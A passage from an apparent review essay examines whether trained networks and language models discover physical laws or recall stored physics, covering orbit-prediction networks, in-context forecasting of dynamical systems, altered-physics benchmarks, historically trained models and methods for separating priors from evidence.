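Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, proposed an explanation for the orbit network's failure and a fix. The first cause they gave was the coordinate bins. An untrained network treats each bin as an arbitrary symbol, no more closely related to its neighbour than to a bin on the far side of the solar system, so it has to learn the geometry of space from the data. When they examined Vafa's trained network, a linear formula could recover a coordinate from its bin's vector with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

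Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space can't calculate distances, let alone forces. This may be part of the problem, but the network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must have had accurate spatial information in some nonlinear form, a possibility they acknowledge. They also found that finer bins make the map harder to learn. In their tests on sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn a map of the same quality.

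Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors then built up as the network fed its own predictions back into its context, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions in the training contexts, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain coordinates outperformed those that used bins.

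These networks still did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted how far back the network could look. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends on where it is and how fast it is moving, and the last two positions are enough to estimate both. They varied the length of the context and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse:

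| Positions in the context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better forecasts. This makes sense because a small error in either of two positions distorts the velocity estimated from them, and that error carries into every later step. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages such errors out. Judging the networks by their forecasts alone would therefore favour the Keplerian one, even though it represents forces less precisely.

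The two networks learned from the same kind of data and neither had read any physics, so the difference in what they represent must come from the restriction on their context. However, the evidence that one of them "computes" forces is weaker than it looks. For small time steps,

r(t+1) − 2 · r(t) + r(t−1) ≈ (force / mass) · Δt²

so the force is close to a weighted sum of the next position and the last two. If a network holds its two inputs and an accurate prediction in linear form, a probe can read the force from them whether or not the network used a force to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes find only what researchers look for, and an intervention on the force would be a better test.

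The two descriptions are also less distinct than they sound. Every simulated planet orbits a star of the same mass, and once that mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse. In principle, either network could therefore have calculated both the force and the ellipse.

Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so they contain no information about how strongly the star pulls. The Newtonian network, which represents the force almost perfectly, must therefore have memorised the strength of the fixed star's gravity in its weights, just as the earlier predictor of the thrown ball stored g and needed only two heights. It learned this constant without training on any text. Around a star twice as heavy, the network would predict about half the true acceleration, and more observations could not correct the error because its input is limited to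 two positions.

Liu and colleagues asked what a probe can read from a network's activations, while Vafa and colleagues asked how a network extrapolates after retraining. A network whose activations contain the force might still fail Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe, so the first finding does not refute the second.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins, varied the star's mass and tried other ways of supplying a bias. In one version, the network was also trained to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The mean squared error of the forecasts, averaged over five training runs, fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), although the network did not use its estimates when forecasting. When both versions also received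 velocities and masses as inputs, the advantage was smaller and appeared in only three of the five runs.

Another version added a component that compared the positions and motions of the two bodies. This reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.06 in three runs, but the forecasts conserved angular momentum less well than before. As with Newton and Kepler, the more accurate forecaster followed the physics less closely.

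Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, with 25 known forces per orbit. They measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. A second network averaged 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations would change as a planet moved. It kept an advantage when the star's mass doubled, scoring 0.41 against the ordinary network's 0.27. Its earlier training included no forces, so changing how it learned from trajectories made forces easier to learn later. However, the scores are low and come from a single training run.

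### Forecasting a system absent from training

A network can also forecast an unfamiliar system without representing forces or ellipses. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a single variable from one system of equations and tested them on a different system. Across 100 pairs of systems, the networks forecast the new system better than simple baselines such as predicting the average.

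According to Bao and colleagues, the networks begin by reconstructing the unobserved part of a system's state. A pendulum's angle at one moment doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two successive angles do. Takens' theorem generalises this. If a system's motion has d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive readings of one variable are usually enough to reconstruct its essential geometry. Bao and colleagues trained each network on a system with three variables, then tested the networks on systems with 3 to 25. The number of past readings that best accounted for a network's predictions grew in proportion to the dimension of the new system. The networks must have picked up information about the dimension from the context, because a single variable does not directly show how many others there are. Duthé and colleagues found a similar reconstruction in one-layer transformers that had enough context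 and wide enough activations.

The network then has to predict how the reconstructed state will change. Suppose one divides the possible states into cells and counts how often each cell follows each other cell in the context. These counts give an estimate of the transfer operator, a rule that turns the probabilities for the present into probabilities for the next moment:

p_next(b) = Σ P(a → b) · p_now(a), summed over all cells a

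Here P(a → b) is the share of visits to cell a that were followed immediately by cell b. The transformers that learned to predict unfamiliar Markov chains used the same kind of counting, which requires no law of motion.

Bao and colleagues worked out the operator implied by a network's predictions and compared it with the true one. The slowest patterns of change in the two matched closely. The error in the long-run distribution of states also fell roughly in proportion to 1/C, where C is the length of the context, as expected if the network counts transitions. Both findings fit their account, but they could also fit others. Any accurate forecaster would imply roughly the right operator, and the error of a method that fits a few constants to data often shrinks at the same rate.

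The training system still influenced how well the networks forecast new systems. Over 500 pairs of systems, the loss on the new system tended to rise with its statistical distance from the training system, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Early in training, forecasts of new systems also got worse for a period while forecasts of the training system were still improving. So although their training contained no stated physics, the networks adapted to their context from a prior that they had learned from one particular system and that helped more with some systems than with others.

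### Copying from the context

*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes an even simpler method that works surprisingly well. It takes the last few readings, searches the context for the most similar earlier stretch, and copies whatever followed it. It needs no training and uses no equations. An induction head does much the same with single tokens.

Zhang and Gilpin compared this copying algorithm with six pretrained forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems, in which small errors grow rapidly. With 512 readings as context, the algorithm beat all six on average. Chronos, the best transformer, also often copies from its context, and it needs about a million times as much computation. Chronos did better than the algorithm when the context was short, perhaps because Chronos is good at continuing a local trend.

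The accuracy of copying improves with context in a predictable way:

error ∝ L^(−1/d)

Here L is the length of the context and d is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. A longer history is more likely to contain a close match to the present state. If d is 2, a context four times as long halves the error. Copying alone therefore produces forecasts that improve steadily with more data, a pattern that can look like the gradual discovery of a law. Song and colleagues found that Qwen3's errors shrank with a longer history, but this is weak evidence that it inferred any mechanics. However, plain copying would not be enough for their chain, because it would miss the steady drift.

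Copying favours repetition, so it fails when a system never returns to an earlier state. If friction makes each swing of a pendulum 10% smaller than the last, a forecast copied from the previous swing will be about 11% too large. The second-order rule described earlier can predict the shrinking swings because it can fit both the friction and the frequency.

A programmer chose this bias for the algorithm, but in the pretrained models it comes in large part from training. TimesFM and Time-MoE were trained to minimise squared error, and their forecasts of chaotic systems tend to settle towards the average. Chronos was trained to assign probabilities to tokens, which makes its forecasts more likely to keep oscillating. Zhang and Gilpin attribute the difference largely to these training objectives.

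Zhang and Gilpin suggest that a model which can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics. That seems reasonable, but a model that beats copying hasn't necessarily learned the physics either, since a table of transitions might also beat it. They recommend tests that a model cannot pass by copying, such as inferring a quantity that the data do not show directly, or predicting how a system behaves under conditions that never occur in the context.

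## Experiments in worlds with altered physics

Unlike networks trained only on trajectories, the language models that people use have been trained on many physics textbooks. Researchers cannot easily remove that knowledge from the weights, so some change the physics instead. If gravity in a simulated world weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of distance squared, a model that applies Newton's law from memory gets the forces wrong. A model that gets them right has probably used the measurements from that world.

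Suppose the force between two bodies is 1.000 at a distance of 1. At a distance of 4, Newton's law gives 0.0625 and the altered law gives 0.125. Adjusting the gravitational constant doesn't help, because a constant that fits one distance is wrong by a factor of two at the other. But a model that expects the force to follow some power of distance can find the altered law from two readings:

exponent = log(0.125 / 1.000) / log(4 / 1) = −1.5

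This calculation also depends on stored physics, because it assumes that the force follows a power law, which two readings cannot establish. The right answer in the altered world therefore cannot come from a stored constant or a stored law, but it could still come from a stored family of laws.

### Which stored knowledge an alteration removes

Benchmarks differ in how far they depart from real physics. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the exponents and operators in familiar equations. DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann and colleagues, has worlds that include forces that reverse over time and particles that the model cannot see. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a room with coloured balls and changed one law at a time, sometimes to a rule with no counterpart in physics.

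| Alteration | Stored knowledge that now misleads | Stored knowledge that still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity is 9.0 m/s², not 9.81 | The constant | The law of constant acceleration |
| Attraction weakens with distance to the power 1.5 | Newton's law of gravitation | Forces often follow a power of distance |
| Heavier balls fall more slowly | All masses fall alike | Each ball still accelerates steadily |
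| A force reverses every few seconds | Forces depend only on present positions and velocities | Many changes over time are periodic |
| Invisible particles exert forces | The visible bodies explain the motion | Each particle still obeys a force law |
| One ball copies another's launch velocity 12 seconds later | Motion changes only when a force acts | Motion is ordinary between these events |

Some of a model's stored knowledge remains relevant under each of these alterations. Even the last case has objects with positions, mostly smooth motion, and a rule that stays the same throughout. These benchmarks can therefore test only whether a model can do without particular kinds of stored knowledge.

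Some of the altered laws also resemble formulas from known physics. One of the DiscoverPhysics worlds uses a Yukawa force, which fades exponentially with distance and which physicists have long used to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. In one of Yang and colleagues' scenes, momentum is mv/(1 − v²/v_max²), the formula from special relativity without its square root. A model could therefore get close to these altered laws by recalling the formulas they resemble.

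### Changes to familiar equations

For NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues began with 12 textbook laws. They made one or two changes to a law, such as turning a square into a cube or an addition into a multiplication, to create an easy version. They then made one or two further changes for a medium version, and one or two more for a hard version. In each equation, they adjusted the units of a constant so that the units on both sides still matched. This produced 108 laws. The model had to find each law in isolation, within a simple system and within a complex system. The prompt supplied the other equations in the system, and the model chose the inputs for its experiments. An answer counted as correct if it had the right mathematical form, regardless of the values of its constants.

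GPT-5, the best of the 11 models, averaged 75.9%:

| | Easy law | Medium law | Hard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on its own | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

GPT-5's accuracy hardly fell as isolated laws moved further from their textbook forms, but it fell much more when the same laws were part of a larger system. This suggests that GPT-5 had more trouble isolating a law's effects than departing from the familiar equation. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 88.2% on easy isolated laws to 36.8% on hard ones, but the hard laws are also more complex, so their distance from the textbook may not explain the drop. Knowing the original laws was clearly not enough to find the altered ones, since GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on text about the originals too and averaged just 5.8%.

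Slight noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Access to a code interpreter helped weaker models but made stronger ones less accurate. Zheng and colleagues attribute this decline to the stronger models switching too early from exploring to refining a wrong formula. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) tests newer models on NewtonBench without noise, which removes one of the benchmark's main difficulties.

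*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark of 118 problems from six disciplines, each with a published formula. To measure how familiar each formula was, the researchers first gave 14 models only a description of the input and output variables and asked for the formula. All 14 models could reproduce 11 of the formulas, and no model could reproduce any of another 46. The researchers then added new terms to the formulas and let the models query a simulator that followed the altered versions.

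Knowing the original formula helped the models recover that part of the altered law, but made no visible difference to how often they recovered the whole law. They recovered the original part 92% of the time when every model knew the formula and 61% of the time when none did. They recovered the complete law, including the new terms, 12 to 13% of the time in both cases. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light dims as it passes through a substance, all 14 models found the published form but none found the whole altered law.

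Judging by these figures, familiarity with a formula might also make the complete law harder to find. Among the runs that recovered the published part, about one in seven also found the rest of the law when the formula was familiar, against about one in five when it was unfamiliar. Perhaps models stop searching sooner once they have found something they recognise. However, the two groups contain different problems, and the additions to the familiar formulas may have been harder to detect. GPT-6 did best, recovering 42% of the complete laws overall and 39% in the unfamiliar group.

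### Twenty-two invented worlds

In DiscoverPhysics, the prompt states that the laws may differ from ours but does not describe the force or mention any hidden particles. In most worlds, the agent chooses the starting positions and velocities of test particles, and the times at which to measure them. It has up to 16 rounds of experiments, and the simulator adds 5% noise to the positions it returns. The agent can also have a program fit the constants in a law it proposes. Finally, it submits the law as code, with a short explanation.

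Wiemann and colleagues require both to be good. The code must predict new trajectories with a mean squared error below 10% of their variance. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the explanation with a rubric written by people, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. They tested 11 models in all 22 worlds:

| Model | Average explanation score | Worlds solved in one attempt | Worlds solved at least once in five attempts |
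|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 predicted trajectories more accurately than Opus 4.7 but solved fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and refine its constants without reconsidering the underlying idea.

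Textbook physics still applies in some of the benchmark's worlds. Of the 11 worlds whose rules are public, one has an ordinary inverse-square attraction and another has an attraction proportional to 1/r, which is what Newtonian gravity becomes in two dimensions. In a successful run on the 1/r world, Opus 4.7 recognised the two-dimensional version and proposed a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, from theory. The program that fitted the constant to the noisy data then changed it to 0.191, although the judge had accepted the theoretical value as accurate. Recall therefore seems to have done better than fitting in this run.

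A world designed to be unfamiliar can still follow a textbook law. In one such world, the force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the equation behind ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law, and its predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation only 0.5 because it treated an inverse-square law as the standard answer that the world was designed to rule out. But in two dimensions, a fractional power of one half produces a force of exactly 1/(2πr²), and Qwen3.5 had estimated the constant at 0.16. If the simulator used that power, Qwen3.5 had found the right force and was marked down for not naming the equation behind it. Either way, a model could pass the trajectory test in this world with a textbook law and one fitted constant.

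### What a failure can mean

A model may fail in an altered world because it relied on memorised physics, because the experiments were uninformative, or because it reasoned poorly about good ones, so a wrong answer alone does not show which was the cause.

For example, suppose an agent considers only Newton's exponent of 2 and the altered exponent of 1.5, and its prior favours Newton by 99 to 1. It measures the force at two distances, r₁ and r₂, with an error of about 5% in each reading. If the altered law is true, each pair of readings typically changes the log odds in its favour by

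(0.5 · ln(r₂/r₁))² / (2 · 0.005)

where 0.005 is the combined variance of the two relative errors. With distances of 1 and 1.1, this is about 0.23, so each pair multiplies the odds by only about 1.25. After ten such pairs, the agent still favours Newton by about 10 to 1. With the same readings but even odds at the start, it would favour the altered law by about 10 to 1. And with the original prior but distances of 1 and 4, a single pair would settle the matter, because the log odds would change by about 48. The agent's wrong answer after ten close pairs is therefore a result of both its prior and its choice of distances.

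A model's prior often influences which experiments it chooses. Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Opus 4.7 in a world where attraction periodically turns into repulsion. In one, it noticed oscillating velocities, measured over longer times and found the rule. In the other, it guessed a constant 1/r force from the early motion, then measured at shorter and shorter times, where the oscillation was not visible. It became confident and submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds. Both runs used the same weights, so a fixed bias towards unchanging forces cannot by itself explain the failure.

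Wiemann and colleagues also replaced the agent's experiments with random ones. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with the experiments they had chosen. The open-weight models did about equally well with either, so they seem to have gained little from choosing their own.

The researchers had Opus 4.7 read the transcripts of 50 runs on the public worlds in which one of the two best models had missed the accuracy threshold for trajectories, and name the main cause of each failure. In 15 runs, the agent had not considered the right kind of law. In ten, its code broke down when particles passed too close to each other, and in nine its experiments did not distinguish between rival hypotheses. Most of the remaining failures came from code that did not match the agent's reasoning, real effects dismissed as noise, or stopping too early. These figures are rough, because when Opus 4.7 classified the same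 runs a second time, it attributed only eight failures to not considering the right kind of law. In both classifications, though, most failures had a different main cause.

In the inverse-square world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law but still failed because their code could not handle a particle heading straight through the centre, a problem unrelated to altered physics.

The result in the world with invisible particles looks more like the effect of a strong prior. No model proposed hidden sources of force in any run. Opus 4.7 once measured accelerations 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. Astronomers proposed dark matter to explain a similar discrepancy, which is certainly covered in the models' training data. The models probably had the right idea in their stored knowledge but didn't apply it.

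Changing an agent's procedure can greatly improve its results even when the model's weights stay the same. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) made agents keep several rival hypotheses, each written as a causal model. Before every experiment, the agent recorded what each hypothesis predicted, and it chose experiments for which the predictions differed most. It then revised the hypotheses that had failed and checked the new versions against all earlier results. In DiscoverPhysics, the share of worlds solved in one attempt rose from 7.3% to 56.4% for GPT-5.5 and from 1.9% to 38.1% for GPT-5.4.

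These large gains show that much of the earlier failure was not due to missing knowledge in the weights, but they don't completely rule out an effect of the prior. Zhao and colleagues offer the agent several possible revisions, including adding a hidden factor. This option may work like the small weight on the open component in the earlier estimate of g, by leading the model to consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored.

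Models can have similar difficulties under ordinary physics. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested them on two-dimensional physics puzzles, including one with a catapult. At the two hardest levels, success was close to zero without practice. When agents could experiment and keep notes on what had worked, GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on one of these levels and 76% on the other. Knowing the laws of mechanics was not enough for it to hit a target with a particular catapult. A low score in an altered world may therefore reflect the general difficulty of the task, so it is useful to compare it with a score in an ordinary world.

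### Noticing that a law has changed

Yang and colleagues included such a comparison. Their control scene has three movable balls, a decorative tile and ordinary physics. In each of the other 14 scenes, one law is different. An agent has up to 100 turns to push, throw or hold objects and build its own instruments, such as a pendulum. Its only instructions are to explore freely and report what it learns, so it has to notice anything unusual on its own.

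GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs. The other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, never did. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, where the prompt stated the problem.

In one scene, a steady northward force acts on a red ball, but any push or throw in the room suspends the force for ten seconds. When the ball unexpectedly began to move again, GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned collision test and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart, which gave it the evidence it needed to ask the right question, but it continued with its original plan and never compared explanations.

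The scores are low partly because the standard is strict. A discovery must include all the conditions under which the law applies, and experiments must support every claim in the report. Of GPT-6 Astra's reports, 97.6% met the second requirement, but only 19.0% stated the full law. For instance, in a scene where red balls attract one another, one report established the attraction between the tested balls but not how it changed with distance. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support.

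In the control scene, the judge rejected 36.1% of all reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations of ordinary motion. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, reported that the decorative tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it. The ball had already been moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. Without a control, a model that reported altered laws in every scene might appear good at discovering them.

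When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose, but only to 28.6%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning, which should have weakened any prior in favour of ordinary physics, from that of the clue, which indicated where to look. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help because GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40.

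How far a law departed from textbook physics also didn't predict its difficulty very well. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 66.7% of runs when one ball copied another's launch velocity after 12 seconds, and in 33.3% when the northward force acted on a ball. Yet a steady force is standard in mechanics, while the delayed copy has no counterpart there. These percentages come from very few runs, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail mainly because they keep applying textbook laws.

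### Hiding the names and the setting

Chen and colleagues left the laws alone in PhysGym and removed the cues that help a model identify them. Each of the 97 problems asks for an equation that relates one quantity to several others, and the model can run up to 100 experiments. At the first level it sees a description of the physical set-up, an explanation of every variable and the usual names. The researchers then removed these one at a time:

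| What the model sees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| No description of the set-up | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Also no explanation of the variables | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| Also no meaningful names | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

Removing all the cues cut success roughly in half. In successful runs, o4-mini used an average of 7 experiments with all the cues and 20 with none. This pattern is what one would expect if stored knowledge normally reduces how much data a model needs, though these models are from 2025 and newer ones may cope better.

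With a full description, a model can in principle derive the equation from known physics without doing any experiments, which takes reasoning as well as stored knowledge. It can't do this without the description, so the drop does not measure how much the models had relied on recalling a finished formula. For Gemini and o4-mini, the largest drop came when the description was removed, while the variables still had their usual names and explanations. Removing only the names, at the last step, lowered these two models' scores by 4 to 5 percentage points.

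The cues mattered most in complicated problems. With ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only when given all the cues, perhaps because there are too many possible equations to search without guidance. But models solved some problems only when given fewer cues, so a familiar description can occasionally mislead a model.

### Models trained only on old texts

Another way to make recall impossible is to keep the relevant knowledge out of the training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026).

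This test would leave general relativity out of the training texts but include the knowledge Einstein used to develop it. By 1911, physicists had Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and special relativity, and mathematicians had a geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's predictions. Einstein had already proposed that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A model that passed would have drawn heavily on its training texts, even though it went beyond them.

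Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the same discovery to argue that discovery also requires a leap to new assumptions, and that language models are structurally incapable of it. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have arrived at the theory by induction, because there was very little experimental data to generalise from, or by deduction, because it only works out the consequences of existing assumptions. The point about scarce data seems right, and it means that Einstein had to rely mostly on his prior. But it does not follow that a language model's prior could never suggest the right assumptions. Hassabis's test is meant to find out whether it could.

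Several groups have already trained models on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares some of them, including TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion weights and a cut-off of 1913, close to Hassabis's date. The largest, Talkie, has 13 billion weights. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, including scientific journals and patents. That cut-off is too late for a test on general relativity, but Talkie could be tested on later discoveries such as nuclear fission.

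The most direct attempt at an Einstein test uses a smaller model, GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论，研究者训练GPT-1900尝试发现光量子等* (2026) that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained it to see whether it could rediscover light quanta, special relativity and general relativity. The article gives no results. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model this small might struggle even with physics problems whose solutions were in its training data. A fair test would first check that the model can solve difficult physics problems from the period its training data covers.

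A success would raise the question of whether later knowledge had leaked into the training data. One rough check is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that Talkie's loss is 1.14 bits per byte on text from before its 1930 cut-off and 1.61 on later text, an increase of 41%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a modern model with a 2023 cut-off, the increase is 42%. The similar increases suggest that later text is about as unfamiliar to Talkie as it is to Llama, which is good evidence against large-scale leakage. But a few paragraphs on relativity might be enough to spoil the test, and they would barely change an average over so much text.

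Later knowledge can leak in even when every source is old. The text has to come from scans of printed pages, and modern recognition software that uses AI can insert present-day facts as it transcribes them. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that Talkie's developers used conventional software for this reason. Leaks can also come from modern prefaces in reprinted books and from present-day example conversations used to train a historical model to chat. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 is much cheaper than training a new one, but *Time Machine Experiments* warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

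The prompt can also give away part of the answer. Someone who asks GPT-1900 whether a person falling from a roof would feel their own weight has already picked out the idea that started Einstein towards general relativity.

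## What a claim of discovery should test

Testing a model on altered physical laws, or training it only on old texts, can rule out some kinds of stored knowledge, but neither method shows how the model combined its remaining knowledge with the data in its prompt. A correct answer doesn't show this either, because many combinations of prior knowledge and evidence lead to the same answer.

### Four predictors with one answer

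Suppose a language model gets four readings of g from an invented planet, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The readings average 9.0, and the model answers 9.41, about halfway to the textbook value of 9.81. Perhaps it treated the textbook value as worth four readings:

estimate = (w · stored value + n · average) / (w + n)

Here n is the number of readings and w is the weight of the stored value, measured in readings. But a stored value of 9.54 with a weight of 12 readings also gives 9.41. A crude rule that always answers halfway between the textbook value and the readings gives 9.41 too, as does the earlier mixture of a textbook and an open component if the textbook component starts with a weight of 87%.

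| Predictor | 4 readings, average 9.0 | 16 readings, average 9.0 | 4 readings, average 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value 9.81, worth 4 readings | 9.41 | 9.16 | 8.91 |
| Stored value 9.54, worth 12 readings | 9.41 | 9.23 | 9.16 |
| Always splits the difference with 9.81 | 9.41 | 9.41 | 8.91 |
| Mixture with 87% on the textbook component | 9.41 | 9.00 | 8.00 |

With sixteen readings, all four answers differ. A sharper conflict between the readings and the textbook value makes the mixture drop the textbook value, but doesn't distinguish splitting the difference from treating 9.81 as worth four readings. Researchers therefore need to vary both the number of readings and how strongly they conflict with the textbook value.

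Even then, two different predictors can give identical estimates. One gives the stored value the weight of four readings and counts each new reading in full. The other gives the same stored value the weight of one reading and counts each new reading as a quarter. After four readings, the standard deviation of g is 0.18 for the first predictor and 0.35 for the second, so it helps to record a model's probabilities as well as its answers.

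The answer also depends on whether a predictor outputs the average of its distribution or the most probable value. For the mixture, the average is 9.41 and the most probable value is about 9.70. Someone who mistook 9.70 for the average would conclude that the predictor gives the textbook value much more weight than it does.

Psychologists have long argued about this problem. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that Bayesian models of the mind are too unconstrained, partly because researchers rarely measure the environment that is supposed to justify the prior or compare several Bayesian models of the same task. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that the field does both. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, asked the practical question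 of which hidden priors an experiment can recover, given that different combinations of model elements can produce indistinguishable behaviour.

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) give a fairly precise answer for simple perceptual judgements in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*. They studied observers who see a noisy stimulus and report an estimate of it. Each observer has a prior and a loss function, which defines how bad it considers errors of different sizes. When the noise is small and the same on every trial, many pairs of prior and loss function explain the reports equally well. Data from several noise levels are usually enough to identify both.

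In simulations, even 40,000 trials at one noise level did not always identify the loss function, and going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials. Varying the viewing time also helped with data from people who had reproduced the tilt of a briefly shown pattern. With 2,000 trials at a single viewing time, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, but the difference could exceed 20 when the same number of trials was split between two very different viewing times.

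One exception is a common model of how people judge time intervals, in which researchers can't separate the prior from the loss function however many noise levels they test, though changing the range of intervals that people experience may work. The proofs also assume that the observer is Bayesian, which is still disputed for language models. But the practical advice is easy to apply to these models, since anyone who writes a prompt can choose how noisy its readings are.

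### Moving the prior and the evidence separately

The easiest way to change a language model's prior without changing its data is to change the words around the numbers. *LLM Processes* (Requeima et al., 2024) gives a model some observations and a text description, then reads off its probabilities for new values. The paper notes that these probabilities can be treated as the model's beliefs, or the model can be used simply as a tool that produces a valid distribution. A claim of discovery depends on interpreting the probabilities as beliefs, but good forecasts only support using the model as a tool.

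*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used names to separate prior from evidence much more sharply. It built 25 tasks from physical formulas and set the two inputs of each formula equal to each other in every example. If the formula were kinetic energy, ½mv², m would equal v in all the examples, so they could not show which input is squared. For inputs of 2 and 4, the answer is 16 if the second input is the velocity and 8 if the first one is. Only the names show which input is the velocity, and swapping them reversed the relation that the models predicted.

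The researchers then replaced more and more of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. Predictions shifted gradually towards the examples, and Ma, Chen and colleagues consider this consistent with Bayesian updating in four of the five models. The swap is convincing evidence that the models use stored knowledge when the data are ambiguous. The gradual shift is weaker evidence that they follow Bayes' rule, because a model that roughly weighted the names against the examples would also shift gradually.

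Researchers can also try to change the prior inside the network. In activation steering, they do this by adding a multiple of the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes a model's prior, while examples in the prompt add evidence:

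log odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

The odds are for one concept against its opposite. Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log prior odds without steering. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. For example, if b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the model needs 16 examples before it favours the concept. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4 examples.

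They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples of someone answering yes or no to statements that fit a particular outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning. They fitted its four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 across five outlooks. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the model would switch, with a correlation of 0.97.

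This is impressive, although the formula describes average behaviour and works only for moderate steering, usually in just a few layers. In one other model, steering had no clear effect. It is less clear that steering changes a prior, because Bayes' rule adds the log odds from every source, so a constant shift could equally come from one extra piece of evidence of fixed strength.

With only two hypotheses, the odds describe the belief completely. A belief about a continuous quantity such as g also has a width, which determines how easily new data will move it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured something close to this width. They gave nine open-weight models information about a coin, then added new flips and compared how strongly the answer followed the old information (a) and the new flips (S). The old belief is then worth

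w = m · a / S

flips, where m is the number of new flips. For a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior that has seen 64 flips and then sees 16 more, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so w is 64, as it should be.

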